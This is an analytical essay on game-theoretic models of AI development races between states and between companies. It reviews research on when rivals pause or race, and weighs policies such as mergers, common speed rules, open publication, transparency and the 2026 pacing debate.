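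Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on expert surveys. A state that pauses can still win, and does so safely. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, so W, the winner's advantage, does the same job as enmity in the Armstrong model. At W = 1 the winner takes everything. A catastrophe costs both sides C, which can be larger than 1. With s for a state's level of safety (1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races), state i's expected payoff against state j is

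P(i wins) × [s_i − (1 − s_i)C] + P(i loses) × [s_j(1 − W) − (1 − s_j)C].

The more capable state is likelier to win, but a state that races gains ground on one that pauses. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Preemption.** Both states race, because they fear losing more than catastrophe.
- **Trust.** Each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because cutting corners is its best chance.
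- **Safe Harmony.** Catastrophe looks so bad that both pause.

The outcome depends on how large C is. These are the values of C at which the states' choices change, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues with their lower setting for uncertainty:

| | W = 1 | W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states: each pauses if the other does | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Equal states: each pauses even if the other races | 8.9 | 5.9 |
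| Leader ahead by 0.2: leader pauses even if the laggard races | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Leader ahead by 0.2: laggard pauses if the leader does | 3.6 | 2.2 |

Two equal states in a winner-take-all contest can keep up a mutual pause once they think a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. But until that ratio reaches 8.9, they can also get stuck in a race, because neither wants to be the only one to pause. Letting the loser keep 30% of the value lowers both thresholds. Governments that fear catastrophe less could then agree to pause, though they would still have to trust each other over a wide range of ratios. When one state is ahead, the one behind is harder to persuade to pause.

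Uncertainty matters even more in this model. Doubling it at W = 1 reduces the 8.9 to 2.2. This setting changes how reliably the more capable state wins, much like decisiveness in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the two states always wins.

The model may also make pausing look better than a real moratorium would be. In the model, states that pause still get superintelligence, without any risk, whereas neither state would get it under a lasting ban. Governments, not just researchers, also have to believe that C is high. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, but their examples of government action come mostly from 2023 and 2024, such as President Biden's executive order on AI safety. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, find that the Trump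 administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people want.

### Whether China is racing

For the United States, the value of holding back depends on p, the chance that its rival, China, races. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that Beijing would start racing once it saw what AI could do, and that it could compete by building power plants faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. One sign in his favour is that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has since announced a plan to work towards superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment.

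A company's ambitions can differ from its government's policy, however. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that "US-associated actors" created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and the United States, says that Chinese companies focus on getting cheap, good-enough AI into wide use. He also notes that China's government makes companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, even though Washington now allows the sale. A government racing all-out would be unlikely to do that unless it cared more about building up its own chip industry.

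On balance, the evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but not racing for superintelligence as a national project. That could change quickly, for example in response to American policy. Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a Chinese official who believed him would have a reason to start racing.

Aschenbrenner wants a lead of about two years, so that the United States could use six months of it for safety at a critical moment and then offer China a deal. The Armstrong model supports part of this, since a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead. But Graylin estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, and Aschenbrenner says a two-month lead leaves no margin for safety. Racing helps only if it widens the gap, and it won't if China speeds up too.

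One argument against a treaty is that cheating would be too tempting. Cold War agreements left each side with thousands of warheads, so a few secret extra ones would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a single hidden project could be enough to win. This is a strong objection to any moratorium that relies on promises.

Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could solve the problem, because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary commercial AI. That was more plausible in 2024. If METR is right, the models Anthropic builds for its business are already speeding up the research that leads to more powerful ones, so inspectors would have to watch commercial companies too. Large data centres are fairly easy to monitor, so a moratorium could work for some years, until better algorithms let people do the same work on ordinary hardware.

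Some cooperation requires much less trust. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest similarly sharing methods for keeping AI under control, since neither country would gain if the other lost control of a superintelligence.

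## Why companies speed up and which policies could slow them

A company can have two reasons to develop AI faster than would be good for the industry as a whole. It wants the prize for coming first, and it bears only part of the risk it creates, since a catastrophe would also ruin its rivals. Making the prize smaller would slow the race if the prize is the main reason, but if the shared risk matters more, companies would go too fast even if second place paid as well as first.

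### How much of the racing the prize explains

Gan separates the two reasons in a model of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three companies spends a fixed 5% of its computing on safety research and decides how to split the rest between making its models more capable and serving customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower company knows more about controlling its AI when it reaches each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all three.

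If the three companies survive, each has a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times that amount. The winner ends up with four times as much as each loser, so the contest is winner-take-most. A company a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

A company accepts another month of delay if that month cuts the total risk by more than some minimum. The minimum depends on who decides and whether speed wins the prize:

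Common rule: r

Separate companies, no prize for speed: Nr

Racing companies: Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, N the number of companies, κ the strength of the contest (how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning) and π the prize's share of the industry's total value. Under a common rule, the companies weigh all the risk against getting their profits a month later. A company deciding alone counts only 1/N of the risk it adds, so a month's delay must remove N times as much risk to be worthwhile. The last term is there because a company that waits also improves its rivals' chances. With Gan's numbers, the minimum reduction in risk is 0.25% a month under a common rule, 0.75% without a prize for speed and about 8.3% in a race.

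These are the results when full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The 37 months come from putting the research share into Gan's formula:

| | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Prize remains, but each company counts all the risk it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
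| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, research almost stops, but AI still advances because the companies' computing power keeps growing. Such a long delay seems to cost little partly because the model leaves out the money companies would earn from better AI systems along the way. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by no more than 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

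Removing the prize first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. If companies first have to count all the risk they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. The order matters because the effects of the prize and the uncounted risk multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the risk acts as if every gain from speed were three times as large. Averaged over both orders, the prize explains 65% of the gap. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize explains 44%, and the bigger cause is that companies bear only part of the risk.

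Nobody has measured how strong the contest is. Gan assumed that racing companies would devote half their computing to capability research, then set κ to produce that result. With half that κ, they would devote 8% to it and the risk would be 49%. With twice that κ, they would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81%. The 75% risk at full speed is also a judgement, taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk is below about 12%, no value of κ fits, because companies would devote more than half their computing to capability research even without a prize for speed. So we can't conclude from the 65% that the prize causes most of the racing in the real industry.

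### What people do in a race game

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reported on 338 people who played a race game online in pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds and could end at any time after that.

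The player in front at the end won 100 units, and tied players split them. But the winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum set for each version of the game (10%, 60% or 90%).

Any lead won the whole prize, so playing Unsafe even once could greatly raise a player's expected prize. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds and the rival always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe gets 50 of the prize's 100 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins all 100 unless there is a setback. Even in the most dangerous version of the game, the chance of a setback is 10%, so the expected prize rises to 90.

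Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. If a player was level with their rival and had just played Safe, the rival's Unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next.

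The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way. All these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

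The game shows that people will copy a rival's risky choices even when the risk falls on themselves. It can't show how much the prize contributes to this risk-taking, because every version had the same prize. It also leaves out the second reason for going too fast, since a setback never hurt the other player. And one person playing for small stakes doesn't answer to investors or a safety team. Language models are no better as stand-ins for companies. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had several models play the game and found that a model could recall the rules but still lose track of the race or miscalculate the payoffs.

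### Fewer competitors

A government could try to slow the race by allowing the leading companies to merge. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it comes. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explains in an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

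The number of firms also affects whether limits on chips would help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the extra resources on safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when there are many. Limiting chips could therefore backfire in an industry with only a few leading firms.

In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%, while adding a fourth raises it to 81%. But merging the leaders would create some of the concentration of power that people fear from a winner-take-all race, and governments find mergers hard to undo. Each of the two remaining companies would have only one rival that could check it. In the same model, a common rule for three companies lowers the risk much more than a merger does, so mergers look like a poor first choice.

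Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider a public project that puts safety ahead of speed. Such a project could lead private firms to be more careful, but it would give a government control of a very powerful technology.

### A common rule

A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to every company. If one of the three companies in Gan's model slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut the share of their computing used for research only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of the one the rule would bring.

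Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals will slow down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the prize for winning. If the prize is large compared with the rest of their business, they also slow down, because they are now more likely to win and so have more to lose in a catastrophe. If the prize is smaller, they speed up to take advantage. Gan's main example is exactly at the turning point, where rivals don't respond to a small slowdown.

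Requiring companies to put more computing into safety is no substitute for limiting their speed. If each had to put 25% of its computing into safety research instead of 5%, racing companies would take computing from their customers and raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on capability research, it would be 4.1%.

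The main objection to a common rule is that each company would gain by secretly breaking it. The rule also might not apply to foreign companies. In Gan's model, companies would break a voluntary promise even if all of them made it, but that result depends on each company choosing its pace once and keeping to it. A promise is more likely to last if companies can react to each other.

### Open publication

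Gan finds one other way to slow companies to the pace of the common rule, which is for each to publish every discovery about capabilities immediately. This would remove both reasons for going too fast. Nobody could get ahead, so speed would no longer win the prize. Each company's research would also advance all its rivals and increase the danger, so the company would have to take into account all the risk it added.

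In practice, a company that publishes after a delay keeps a head start, and if it also does secret research, it again has a reason to hurry. Releasing an open-weight model doesn't necessarily reveal how its developer made it. The most capable models also remain private, so open releases mostly help followers catch up and don't stop the leaders from pulling ahead again.

The main objection to full publication is that foreign rivals can read whatever American companies publish. Gan leaves this out of the model, although rivalry with China is one of the main reasons people give for racing. There is also little reason to expect a leading company to give up its lead voluntarily, so full publication would need enforcement, as a common rule would.

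### Letting rivals see each other's progress

Companies can be transparent about capabilities without publishing their methods. In the Armstrong model, knowing about rivals can make a race more dangerous, but teams choose only once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any time, so each can hold back as long as the other does, if it can see what the other is doing.

In their model, safety advances at a speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is danger whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. If λ is the rate at which disaster strikes while capability is ahead of safety, and this rate is constant, there are three possibilities:

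- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't keep up permanent pacing.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't.

The middle range is (1 − g)β wide, so it widens as each firm's progress does more harm to the other. In this range, firms can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. They can also keep each other to a safe pace by threatening to race forever if either speeds up.

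The threat works only if firms notice cheating soon enough. If a firm can hide its newest models for a time L, it can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts. In one of their examples, Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3. With these values and a constant λ of 0.9, their formula allows pacing as long as L is at most 0.61, in arbitrary units of time. The limit falls to 0.20 at a λ of 0.7 and to zero at 0.5, so the less dangerous the technology seems, the sooner firms need to spot cheating.

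Racing remains an equilibrium in these examples even when detection is quick. Transparency lets firms that want to pace themselves trust each other, but it won't make them start. Without an understanding about pacing, firms could speed up when they learn that a rival is close, as in the Armstrong model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies. METR's review of Anthropic shows this is possible, though the company's redactions limited what outsiders could learn. For pacing, an evaluator would need to be able to tell rivals how fast a company was moving, even if it kept the company's methods secret.

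### Pacing in the autumn of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for pacing frontier AI development and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who head OpenAI and Google DeepMind, voiced support, as did Elon Musk.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees about the commercial incentives but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A leader can gain from a common limit, because it stays in front if everyone slows down equally.

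On September 29, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Gan describes its four layers of safety controls: monitoring of models inside the company, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed.

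The Accord may still make AI safer if the audits find real problems. In Gan's model, though, it wouldn't slow the race, because each company would gain as much from speed as before. If the audits led companies to spend more on safety, faster research would cancel some of the benefit.

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, which makes it risky for companies to go further by themselves. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could hold safety talks. On September 18, according to AP, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

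The law leaves some room for cooperation. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits against harm to competition, to qualifying research ventures and work on standards. Gan thinks regulators could treat limits on research differently from agreements on prices or output. A typical cartel cuts output to raise prices, whereas Gan's common rule would move computing from research to serving customers. But the model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would be better off.

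In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, the writer Cory Doctorow (2026) suggests that the companies mainly want to escape competition. He argues that they have to keep paying for better models just to keep their customers, who can easily switch chatbots. A pact to stop competing would end this expense but break antitrust law. He suggests that fear of superintelligence could lead the government to permit a pact and also protect the companies from Chinese rivals.

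His account of the competition is plausible, since companies have kept overtaking each other and cheap models have followed close behind. But a company that believed the danger was real would also want relief from this pressure, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues predict that self-interested firms may support common rules for this reason. The companies' self-interest therefore doesn't show that the danger is invented, but it is a good reason to examine the terms of any slowdown, especially whether companies could still compete on price and newcomers could still catch up.

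*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for legislation alongside steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. If a law set the limit on speed, companies wouldn't have to agree on one among themselves, which would remove much of the antitrust problem. The Accord also raises the possibility of turning its commitments into law. But those commitments cover safety controls, so even as law they would leave each company free to choose its own speed.
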